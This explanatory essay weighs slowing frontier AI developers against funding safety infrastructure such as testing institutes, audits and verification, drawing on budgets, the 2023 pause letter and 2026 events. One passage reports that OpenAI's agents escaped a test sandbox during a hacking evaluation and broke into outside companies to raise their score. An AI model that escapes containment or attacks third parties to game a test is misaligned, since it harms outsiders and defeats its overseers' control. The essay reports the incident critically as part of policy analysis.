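# Slowing AI Developers or Building Safeguards: The Debate and the Possible Neglect of Preventive Safety Infrastructure

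## What do slowing developers and building safeguards mean?

People who want to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can try to slow the companies that build it, or build the testing bodies, standards and checks that would make its development safer. Most serious proposals combine the two approaches. Campaigners, funders and governments still have to decide which to prioritize, and they have argued about it a good deal since 2023.

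Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. The American ones usually listed are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. To train a model, a developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through a program on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the program until it predicts well. The developer then trains it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, divides the work into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments and interpreting the results).

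Anthropic's model, Claude, does a growing part of this. By May 2026 it was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. People still chose most of the goals. If AI systems also chose the goals and did the research that produces more capable AI systems, the result would be recursive self-improvement. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened and was not inevitable, but could come before most institutions are ready.

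Three kinds of harm recur in this debate. Misuse means people use a capable model to do damage, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Loss of control means AI systems act against the intentions of the people who run them, and nobody manages to correct or stop them. Social disruption means jobs, politics and the flow of information change faster than institutions can adjust. The distinction matters because hardly any measure helps with all three. For example, patching vulnerable software helps prevent misuse but doesn't address unemployment.

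### Four ways to hold developers back

Competitive restraint means slowing AI developers, by whatever route. One form is a pause, which halts the development of more capable models for a time or until some condition is met. Another is pacing, which slows the growth of capabilities without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed pacing in September 2026 but added that he did not mean stopping. Huamani and Chan (2026) reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that he expected progress to stay rapid, but slower than it otherwise could be.

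The method used to slow developers matters at least as much as the speed of development, and a lot of confusion comes from arguing about one method as though it were another.

A single firm can slow down without anyone's permission. OpenAI paused its model training in July 2026 after a security breach, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. But other firms carry on, and Anthropic judged that a lone pause would mostly change which company leads.

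Rival developers can agree to slow down together. The prisoner's dilemma, mentioned in the Axios headline, is the standard explanation of why they need an agreement. All of them may be safer if all slow down, but a company that slows alone loses ground, so each keeps going. An agreement solves this problem only if each party can tell that the others are keeping it. Antitrust law also restricts what American companies may agree to with their competitors. Anthropic said in June that it would expect to slow or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

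The public can put pressure on developers through open letters, protests, resignations and opposition to new data centres. Developers are not bound to respond, but some supporters of a pause argued in 2023 that this hardly mattered, because a campaign could make reckless development shameful even if no government ever legally required a pause.

Finally, governments can legally require developers to slow down. They can ban training above some threshold or use less direct measures. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, suggested to Huamani and Chan that governments could hold companies responsible for the risks their models pose and limit data centres' access to electricity and water. A law applies even to companies that would never have signed an agreement, but only within one jurisdiction, so advocates of legal limits usually end up discussing treaties.

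An objection to one of these routes may not apply to the others. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers signed a letter acknowledging that each company is under intense pressure not to slow unilaterally. That pressure is a reason not to rely on one firm's conscience, but if anything it is the main reason for wanting agreements or law.

### The parts of preventive safety infrastructure

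A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or the damage of harm from AI without in itself limiting how fast capabilities grow. It can be as small as a filter that blocks requests for weapon designs. Preventive safety infrastructure is the longer-lived kind: lasting institutions, standards, testing capacity, incident reporting and verification tools that people set up before harm occurs. Its main parts are these:

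- Testing institutes examine models for dangerous abilities. Britain's AI Security Institute is a government body of this sort, and its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- Technical standards are agreed written requirements. In 2023 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published one, ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. It sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be.
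- Audits are checks by outsiders on a developer's conduct. Under SB 315, a bill that Illinois passed, auditors assess whether a company follows its own safety framework. Transformer, in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, compared this with a stronger federal proposal, under which CAISI would license the auditors and they would also judge whether the company's measures are adequate against catastrophic risks.
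- Incident reporting lets others learn from a failure. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported a security breach, and about a week later OpenAI disclosed that its own unreleased models had caused it, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) recounts.
- Verification covers the ways for outsiders to check that a developer or a country is keeping a safety rule or a limit. The working examples come from arms control, such as the regime under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Nobody has built the equivalent for a slowdown in AI, and Anthropic pointed out that a training run is far easier to conceal than a missile silo.
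- Societal resilience is the ability of society outside the AI companies to resist, absorb and recover from harm. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Finding the holes is no longer the slow part of cyber defence; patching them is.

The items on this list are at different stages. Governments already run testing institutes and programmers are already patching the software, but verification of a slowdown is still mostly a research programme. Audits are somewhere in between, partly because the companies decide how much an outsider sees. One proposed remedy is the embedded evaluator, an independent assessor who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this in September 2026, and Altman said OpenAI would follow. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings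 Institution told Huamani and Chan that until such commitments are firm and public, the arrangement remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled." She also stressed that regulation has less power if companies lack scientifically valid ways to test and measure their models. That seems right, and it applies to most of the list, because an auditor or a licensing authority with a bad test is not much use.

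### Measures that do both

Some measures both slow developers and build safeguards. One example is a licence that a developer can get only by passing a safety test. The test requires infrastructure, because somebody has to design it, run it and keep the records. The licence also acts as a restraint, because a developer whose model fails may not go ahead, though it places little burden on one whose model passes.

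American policy shows how easily a safeguard could become a way to slow developers. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for companies to share new models with the government before release, so that officials could identify and address security risks. The process doesn't require companies to delay a model, but The Week's *Can we really put the brakes on AI development?* cites Politico's judgment that it could soon lead to mandatory vetting and federal pre-approval. A government with the power to approve models could also withhold approval. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger thezvi calls for better testing requirements and wants any lab that cannot meet them to pause its frontier training until it can.

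People were already debating this overlap in 2023. Some argued that testing and pausing differ mainly in timing. If a test finds a dangerous ability, they said, someone then has to halt, so waiting for the test means leaving the slow work of getting everyone to agree until the last possible moment. Others replied that tests produce information along the way, and that a worrying result may persuade legislators when arguments would not. That reply is fair as long as the tests catch the ability in time, which nobody could promise.

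Safeguards can also slow a developer down even when no licence is required. Altman conceded that monitoring and safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe enough to use) have significant costs, and he expected them to slow progress. Staff and computing power used for monitoring are not available for building the next model. The definition of a safeguard includes the words "in itself" because monitoring serves its purpose whether or not the next model is delayed.

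### The central argument and two replies

The central argument in the debate is that critics of the AI companies should build institutions, standards and verification instead of trying to discourage developers. "Discouraging" here mostly means public pressure and appeals to individual firms to stop. The argument applies less well to a treaty that limits every developer, because running one would first require building much of the same infrastructure.

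Some reply that slowing must come first. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, argued this bluntly in a clause-by-clause response to the July employees' letter. The signers had listed security measures among the things that extra time might allow. "What good are security measures?" he asked, and called them futile once recursive self-improvement begins in earnest. David Krueger, a specialist in responsible AI quoted in The Week, is less dismissive of safeguards. He wants companies to give their AI tools clear purposes and produce evidence that the tools are fit for them. But he thinks the safest course is to stop racing to make AI smarter, under enforceable international limits.

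The other reply is that slowing down and building safeguards depend on each other. A slowdown without verification encourages cheating, because a developer that continues in secret could take the lead. Safeguards may always be a model or two behind unless development slows. By September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was saying that investment in prevention was no longer enough without pacing. thezvi had held a version of this view for a while. Until the Hugging Face breach, he would have opposed forcing a slowdown for its own sake, because the tools for it were poor and it was too early, but he would have supported laying the groundwork immediately so that the option would exist when needed.

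Soares's reply assumes that human safeguards will not hold against a system much smarter than the people guarding it. If he is right, more institutions would do very little to prevent loss of control, whatever their effect on misuse. The interdependence view assumes only that safeguards take time to build and that a slowdown needs checking, and both claims are much easier to believe.

### From the 2023 letter to the White House accord

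OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March 2023. Within days, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), calling on all AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people eventually signed. The signers used public pressure to seek an agreement among rival labs, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly.

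The letter's signers wanted safety infrastructure as well as a pause. They called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. They also wanted the labs to spend the pause writing shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The letter's weak point was that the signers said the pause should be verifiable but, as Fortune (2023) noted at the time, did not say how to verify it.

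The labs did not pause. In May 2023 the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht to campaign for a global halt and an international safety agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. That September researchers, campaigners and sceptics debated in a series of essays what a pause would cover, how to achieve one and whether it might do harm. One sceptical argument was that policymakers had no measured evidence to act on, because advanced AI, unlike nerve gas, had no record of damage. The Future of Life Institute later strengthened its own demands. In 2025 it gathered signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence that would last until there was broad scientific consensus that the technology would be safe and strong public support for building it.

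In 2026, calls to slow AI development began to come from inside the companies. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic on 4 June, said the world should have the option of slowing or pausing development through a coordinated and verifiable mechanism, which did not yet exist. Fortune (2026) slightly overstated this as a call for an industrywide pause. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who co-wrote the essay, told the BBC that the industry had a gas pedal but no brake pedal.

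On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a closed testing environment during a test of their hacking abilities, reached the internet, and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. According to Axios, the agents were trying to get a higher score on the test. Altman called the incident the first security breach he had felt "viscerally," and it changed the tone of the debate. The sceptics of 2023 had asked for a concrete case, and this was one, though it was small compared with the catastrophes that the pause campaigners had in mind.

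The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", came a week later, on 28 July. The signers asked the US government to help develop the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. According to a count that thezvi quotes, they made up about 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and nearly 10% of Anthropic's. The names mattered more than the share, since they included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

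In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives" (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). Days later, on 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown. Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said they agreed. President Trump resisted the idea.

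On 29 September, Washington produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary pact on controls and audits signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei signed it and told reporters it was only "a start."

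## Is preventive safety infrastructure neglected?

Whether preventive safety infrastructure is neglected depends on the comparison. People in this debate use three, often without saying which. Infrastructure may get little money compared with what companies spend on making AI more capable, get little effort compared with what critics put into holding developers back, or fall short of what the danger would justify. Any of these can be true while the other two are false. For example, a city's fire brigade may be the right size even though it costs a tiny fraction of what property developers spend on new buildings.

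According to the newest figures, spending on preventive safety infrastructure is tiny compared with spending on capabilities, and the American and European bodies look too small even for the tasks their governments have given them. There is much less evidence that campaigns to slow AI developers have displaced this infrastructure.

### What Britain, America and the EU have paid for

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the largest and best-funded testing institutes. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that it had £360 million (about $480 million) in government backing and a staff of roughly 100. The headcount is probably a little low, since the institute counts more than 100 technical staff, excluding its policy and operations teams.

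The £360 million is a multi-year total. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, put the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what the British institute gets. That implies roughly $80 million (£60 million) a year for the British institute, so the £360 million would cover about six years. In October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, again without saying over how long (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026).

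The American centre, CAISI, has had unstable leadership this year. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is now also its acting director. The administration has also renamed the centre, replacing "AI" with "Super Intelligence", though most people still use the old initials.

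Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026, but IFP, a Washington think tank, counts about $15 million because the centre can also draw on a loan from a federal technology fund. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that the administration's fiscal 2027 request would raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole by about 14%, although NIST said it would protect the AI work.

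A House committee was less generous than the White House, approving a bill in June that would authorise $20 million a year for the centre until 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment raising it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed.

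The EU's AI Office has considerable powers but too few staff. On 2 August 2026 it gained enforcement powers over the makers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, examine a model, order changes, impose fines and have a model taken off the market, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 staff.

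The office has begun to use them. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. But the national authorities, which handle much of the rest of the law, are behind. By March, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes criticism within Europe of the pace of enforcement and the resources for it.

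### Beside spending on capabilities

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, reported that AI investment this year was on track to exceed the GDP of a top-30 national economy. The thirtieth-largest economy produces more than $400 billion a year. Even if AI investment only matched that figure, it would be more than four thousand times the combined yearly budgets of the British and American institutes.

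The true ratio must be lower, because preventive infrastructure includes more than these two institutes. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have similar bodies, foundations make grants, and developers employ their own safety teams. But even if total spending on preventive infrastructure were twenty times what the two institutes spend, investment in AI would still be about two hundred times larger.

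This ratio is probably weaker evidence of neglect than campaigners for more funding tend to suggest. Testing a product normally costs much less than building it, and a large part of AI investment goes into data centres that serve paying customers, so no particular ratio is obviously right. The growth rates are more worrying. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues also report that revenues from frontier models rose by more than 400% in a year. In November, the American centre's budget was still $10 million. If society needs more testing as models become more numerous and powerful, a flat budget falls further short each year.

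### Beside what the danger would justify

One way to judge neglect is to estimate what it would cost to do the jobs governments have already assigned. IFP did this for CAISI by working out how many people the centre would need for each task in the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary's announcement of the centre, then adding computing, contracts and support staff.

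A limited centre that runs basic tests and writes baseline standards would cost $26 million a year, and one that does everything on the list would cost $84 million. The largest item is designing tests and standards, at $24.6 million. Running the tests and monitoring new models would cost $13.7 million, and sharing the results with industry and other countries would cost $10.2 million. By these figures, CAISI has less than a fifth of the money its tasks require, and the administration's request for 2027 would pay for little more than the limited version.

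A sceptic might lower IFP's estimate, because IFP is arguing for a bigger budget and consulted organisations that do this kind of testing. But the estimate would have to fall a long way to close a gap that size. It also doesn't depend on any view about catastrophe. IFP costed a list written by an administration that has been reluctant to regulate AI at all.

Another of IFP's figures is weaker. IFP calculates that America would spend $850 million a year on its centre if the centre received the same share of the government budget as Britain's institute does. Based on ABC News' figure for the British institute, the federal budget would have to be about ten times Britain's, but the actual ratio is closer to four.

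There is no cost estimate for the EU, but eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission to expand the 36-person team to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The Czech outlet expects officials to act mostly on complaints until then, because they can't check companies systematically.

None of this shows how much spending the risk would justify. That depends on how likely and costly a disaster would be, and on how much the spending would reduce its likelihood. Suppose there is a 1% chance per decade of an AI disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss is then $1 billion a year, and an $84 million centre pays for itself if it cuts the chance of disaster by about a twelfth. If the chance is 10% per decade, a cut of less than one-hundredth is enough. So anyone who takes the risk of catastrophe at all seriously, and thinks testing institutes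 do some good, should find present budgets too low.

People mainly dispute the second condition, that safeguards work. Soares called security measures futile once recursive self-improvement begins, so he would put the reduction in loss-of-control risk near zero. On his view, no amount of spending on safeguards is justified for that purpose, however dangerous AI is. Whether safeguards are neglected relative to the risk therefore depends as much on whether they work as on how dangerous AI is.

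Money may not be the only limit, either. The British institute pays employees below its senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. The House bill caps the number of technical experts CAISI could hire. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the cap but withdrew that one too.

The main figures are these:

| What the figure measures | Figure | Date | Source |
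|---|---|---|---|
| **Infrastructure** | | | |
| British institute, government backing | £360 million, period not given | May 2026 | The New York Times |
| British institute, extra money | £120 million, period not given | October 2026 | HM Treasury |
| British institute, workforce | roughly 100 | May 2026 | The New York Times |
| American centre, appropriation | up to $10 million | fiscal 2026 | Roll Call |
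| American centre, administration's request | $28 million | fiscal 2027 | Gates and Szakal |
| EU unit that evaluates models | 36 staff | July 2026 | Stan |
| **Capabilities** | | | |
| AI investment | more than the GDP of a top-30 economy | 2026 | Bengio and colleagues |
| **Need** | | | |
| American centre, cost of all assigned tasks | $84 million a year | 2026 | IFP |
| EU team, size that think tanks asked for | 160 staff by 2030 | September 2026 | AI Founders |

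### Beside campaigns for restraint

The central complaint in this debate is about where critics put their effort, which government budgets don't measure. Britain could fund its institute generously even if every independent critic campaigned for a pause. A proper test would compare the spending of groups that campaign for a pause or a ban with foundation grants for testing, standards and verification, and with the staff and computing power that developers devote to safety.

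Campaigners for restraint would have to spend nearly $100 million a year to match the government budgets of the British and American institutes alone, and their best-known tool has been the open letter, which costs very little.

Money is a poor measure of effort here. A single biosecurity laboratory in Britain's October package costs £100 million. Campaigners could spend a hundredth of what the institutes spend and still get most of the public attention, which is roughly how 2026 has looked from outside. The heads of the leading companies made international news when they endorsed a slowdown in September, but probably few people have heard of Obernolte's $100 million amendment.

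People are also hard to sort into the two camps. The Singapore Consensus is an agenda for building safeguards, but its steering committee included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the group behind the 2023 letter. Its contributors included someone from ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute also publishes Uuk's newsletter on how the EU enforces its AI law, so the institute's budget would be hard to divide between restraint and infrastructure.

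The complaint makes most sense if attention and money come from a fixed pool, so that campaigning for a pause leaves less for testing. The events of 2026 don't fit that assumption well. Britain's new spending in October came shortly after OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July and calls for a slowdown followed in September. The order of events doesn't prove that alarm produced the money, and in America the centre's budget stayed flat despite equal alarm. But nothing here suggests that campaigners reduced the institutes' funding. The claim that infrastructure gets less public money than campaigns for restraint is very probably false. These figures don't settle whether it gets less of critics' own time and donations.

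### How much of the infrastructure exists

Budgets measure what goes in. What has come out so far is uneven, and some of the gaps have little to do with money.

The general ISO/IEC standard is finished, but the more detailed European standards are late. The EU's law relies on technical standards to specify how companies can comply with its rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those rules, largely because the standards were not ready. The rules will now apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027 and to AI built into regulated products from August 2028.

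In other areas, research is ahead of standards and adoption. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues say that methods for keeping child abuse material out of AI systems are comparatively mature, and that the obstacle is getting companies to standardise and adopt them. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. This is some of the better evidence for the neglect claim, because it describes harm that occurred for lack of standards and incentives, even though the research already existed. Progress is less even for AI agents, which act on their own over many steps. Some safety practices have shared tools, while those for groups of interacting agents are still a research problem.

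Independent testing before release happens mostly by invitation. The British institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. It was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos, and it published its findings six days after the company announced the model. But it has no regulatory power, so a developer could refuse testing, and its researchers don't learn how companies train their top models. The EU can now require access, but it has only 36 people to do the work.

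CAISI, a US government centre, tests frontier AI models but no longer publishes its findings. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that it had been ordered to stop publishing them, and noted that this came soon after Trump's executive order on AI security (Budd 2026). By November it had stopped, and two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that the findings would be toned down to suit the industry, while others hoped that being closer to the president might bring more money. A bigger budget would not by itself restore public access to the findings. ABC News contrasted AI testing with car safety, where government researchers crash-test cars, share the data and set national standards.

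According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage risks as its models improve. Most such risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn parts of it into law.

Incident reporting is compulsory in some places and only proposed in others. California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office since January 2026. At the federal level, a House committee approved a bill for a voluntary programme to track AI flaws. Britain is still working out how companies should report serious incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

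The EU does have a reporting duty, but after July's breach Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post. The duties on model providers had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, weeks after the breach. Now that it can, the next serious incident will be a fairer test of the reporting duty.

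Verification has made the least progress, and for those who want a slowdown that rivals can check, it is the most important gap. The Cabinet Office calls it an "emerging field" and says that details of British support will follow in the coming months. Finland and Norway, backed by 20 other countries and the European Commission, have proposed an international body that would monitor AI safety, but the US government opposes international rules of this kind.

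### Is resilience the most neglected part?

The strongest claim of neglect this year concerns societal resilience. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls it "the most neglected component today" of the defences against AI risk and argues that it should become central.

They place views about AI on a chart with two axes: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the things that hold such change back, such as regulation, habit and slow organisations. Many AI chief executives are high on the first axis and low on the second. They expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Surprisingly, some of the industry's fiercest critics expect the same, which is why they concentrate on slowing the technology. People in the opposite corner treat existing institutions as fixed and want AI to fit around them.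 The missing quadrant is for people who take both AI's power and the obstacles to change seriously.

In medicine, for example, an enthusiast says that AI will soon cure most diseases, and a sceptic replies that clinical trials take years, however quickly a computer finds the drug. The founders of STABL, a research organisation now being started, think the sceptic is right but tends to stop there, when the next step is to ask whether trials could be made faster without making them less safe. They see too few people doing that kind of work and want STABL to do more of it.

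This is persuasive as a description of where people's ideas cluster. The claim that resilience is the *most* neglected defence is harder to accept, because the three give no spending figures to support it and are launching an organisation to fill the gap. Other experts do agree that resilience has had too little attention. The Singapore Consensus made it a fourth main area of research this year, beside risk assessment, safe development and control, because misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone was not enough. In the International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues judged existing resilience work uneven and largely untested, though that does not show it is the least funded defence.

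Britain's October package, however, suggests that verification is more neglected there than resilience. It gave £165 million to biosecurity, including the new laboratory and money for medical countermeasures, £60 million to a programme of AI-assisted cyber defence, and £70 million to a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. This £295 million for resilience is well over twice the £120 million of new money for the institute that tests models. OpenAI and Anthropic are also to contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models.

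But these sums go to defending against biological threats and cyberattacks. Kapoor and colleagues use "resilience" much more broadly, to include how labour markets, professions and public institutions will adapt. The same package set aside £10 million a year for understanding how AI will affect jobs and how the country should prepare. One rich country has begun to fund the defence of hospitals and power stations against attack in earnest, but the case that resilience is neglected is much stronger if it means preparing institutions for rapid change.

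## Why might prevention be underfunded?

Developers, governments and the companies' critics could all pay for more preventive safety infrastructure, but each group has its own reasons not to. Developers may wait for one another to pay for shared projects, and may expect others to bear some of the harm from a catastrophe. Governments get little credit for preventing disasters. Critics may prefer a campaign they can start immediately, or doubt that new institutions would be ready in time.

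### A facility worth building that nobody builds

Economists call something a public good if one person's use doesn't leave less for others and the provider can't stop people from using it. Street lighting is the usual example. A published test for dangerous abilities comes close, because any developer, regulator or customer can use it.

Suppose a shared testing facility costs 100 and is worth 40 to each of five developers. Its total value is 200, so it is worth building, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose 60.

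If all five developers split the facility's cost of 100, each pays 20, receives a benefit worth 40, and gains 20. If one refuses, the other four pay 25 each and gain 15, while the refuser gains the full 40. If a second refuses, the remaining three pay about 33 each and still gain about 7. Two developers would have to pay 50 each and would lose money. Any three could therefore build the facility without help, but each developer would rather be one of the two who don't pay, so all five may wait for the others to build it.

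There are several ways to change this result:

- With a levy, the government charges each developer 20 and builds the facility. Each is 20 better off than before, and nobody can hold out.
- With a mandate, the law requires every developer to put its models through tests of this kind. Going without is no longer an option, and a fifth of a shared facility is much cheaper than a private one.
- With a club, only members who pay 20 can use the facility. A developer that stays out saves 20 and loses 40, so all five join without any law.

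A club of developers can fund a shared safety facility through membership fees only if it can withhold enough of the benefits from non-members. Suppose membership costs 20 and members each gain 40, but 30 of that comes from published findings and a lower risk of an accident that would damage the whole industry. Outsiders get that 30 anyway, so joining adds only 10 and isn't worth the fee. Developers also don't count benefits to everyone else. If a better facility cost 300 and was worth 200 to them and 500 to the public, the club wouldn't build it even if every developer joined.

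*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies this argument to the tests that measure what frontier models can do. Whoever creates a good test pays for the experts and the validation, while regulators, customers and other researchers share the benefit. The problem gets worse as models improve. Old tests stop distinguishing between the best models, which makes valid tests more valuable but also more expensive.

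Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes a similar case about safety research, which costs a lot up front and often helps rivals too. He thinks competition encourages some of this work, such as stopping chatbots from inventing facts, because it wins customers. But preventing rare catastrophes brings no reliable advantage over rivals. As evidence of neglect, he cites reports that companies rushed their tests for dangerous abilities, OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on the control of superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority.

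This evidence fits the public-good explanation, but companies' haste could also explain it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market.

Clubs exist in other industries. American car insurers jointly fund a research institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars withstand crashes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes that AI developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, like one that serves the nuclear industry. The mutual would pay for safety research that no single member wants to fund. Trout also favours a mutual, but doubts that developers would form one unless the government made them insure against catastrophes. He works for an AI insurance company, so he has an interest in that conclusion. Still, the same conclusion follows from the example if most of the benefit goes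 to outsiders.

### Success that nobody sees

One possible reason governments themselves spend too little on prevention is the preparedness paradox. If a safeguard works, no disaster follows, and people may conclude that the danger was exaggerated and the money wasted. Free-riding among developers doesn't explain this underspending, because a government can impose a levy.

The best-known evidence comes from natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined records of federal spending, disaster damage and votes in American counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. They then tested whether the president's party did better in a county when spending there rose, controlling for national swings, lasting differences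 between counties, disaster damage and the party's previous vote.

Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, and an estimated $27,000 of relief produced one extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. The federal government's spending followed the same pattern, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

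Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within a single election cycle and about $15 in total, after allowing for interest and for the projects wearing out. They estimated that spending another $1 per American, or $291 million, would have brought a net gain of about $4 billion. They acknowledged that this gain is probably too high, because $15 is an average and governments tend to do the most urgent projects first.

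The study is weaker evidence that voters fail to reward preparedness because they don't see it. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, but not collective relief such as clearing debris. They also gave no more credit for big preparedness projects than for small ones, though big projects should be easier to notice. So part of the explanation may be that people reward money they receive. Healy and Malhotra had no measure of media coverage and couldn't test how much voters had heard about preparedness.

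Later research suggests that voters do value prevention when they know about it. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021. 69% said the government should prioritise prevention, while 20% chose relief. The survey also described governors running for re-election who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention or relief. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

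People sometimes give survey answers that make them look good, but referendum results are consistent with the surveys. Voters approved 82% of the state referendums on disaster preparedness that Gilens and colleagues found, compared with 75% of similar referendums on all subjects. Only 11 were on disaster preparedness, so the gap means little, but the results don't suggest that voters are hostile to prevention.

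Researchers tell survey respondents what the governor did, but real voters often don't know. Gilens and colleagues suspect that prevention gets too little publicity, partly because politicians underestimate its popularity. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 study of legislators, supports the point about politicians.

Voters may also doubt that prevention works. In *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?* (Hartmann, 2023), people in flood-prone southern Malawi chose between imaginary candidates for parliament. They gave more credit for relief efforts than for preparedness efforts, but when they learned that the preparedness had worked, they valued it about as much as effective relief. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) uses a theoretical model to show that even fully rational voters may punish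 extra spending on prevention, because they can't be sure of a politician's motives.

If that is right, publishing the results of AI testing matters a good deal. CAISI no longer publishes its findings, so it can't show voters the problems it has caught. Testing institutes also have no equivalent of the $15 estimate, because there have been too few large AI disasters to measure how much damage testing prevents.

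A visible disaster can increase support for spending on prevention, but perhaps not for long. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Californians approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control, although experts had been warning about California's levees for some time. In New Orleans, 30% of residents named repairing the flood defences as one of their top two rebuilding priorities in late 2006. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection and levees as their top concern. The questions differed, so the true fall was probably smaller, but it is a bad sign for any institute that depends on the alarm following July's breach at Hugging Face.

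### Asking is cheaper than building

People usually say that critics call for restraint rather than build safeguards because a call for restraint takes little effort or money. A few people can draft an open letter in a week, anyone can understand "stop", and the burden of complying falls on developers. A safety institute, by contrast, needs money every year, scarce experts and a long time to become good at its job.

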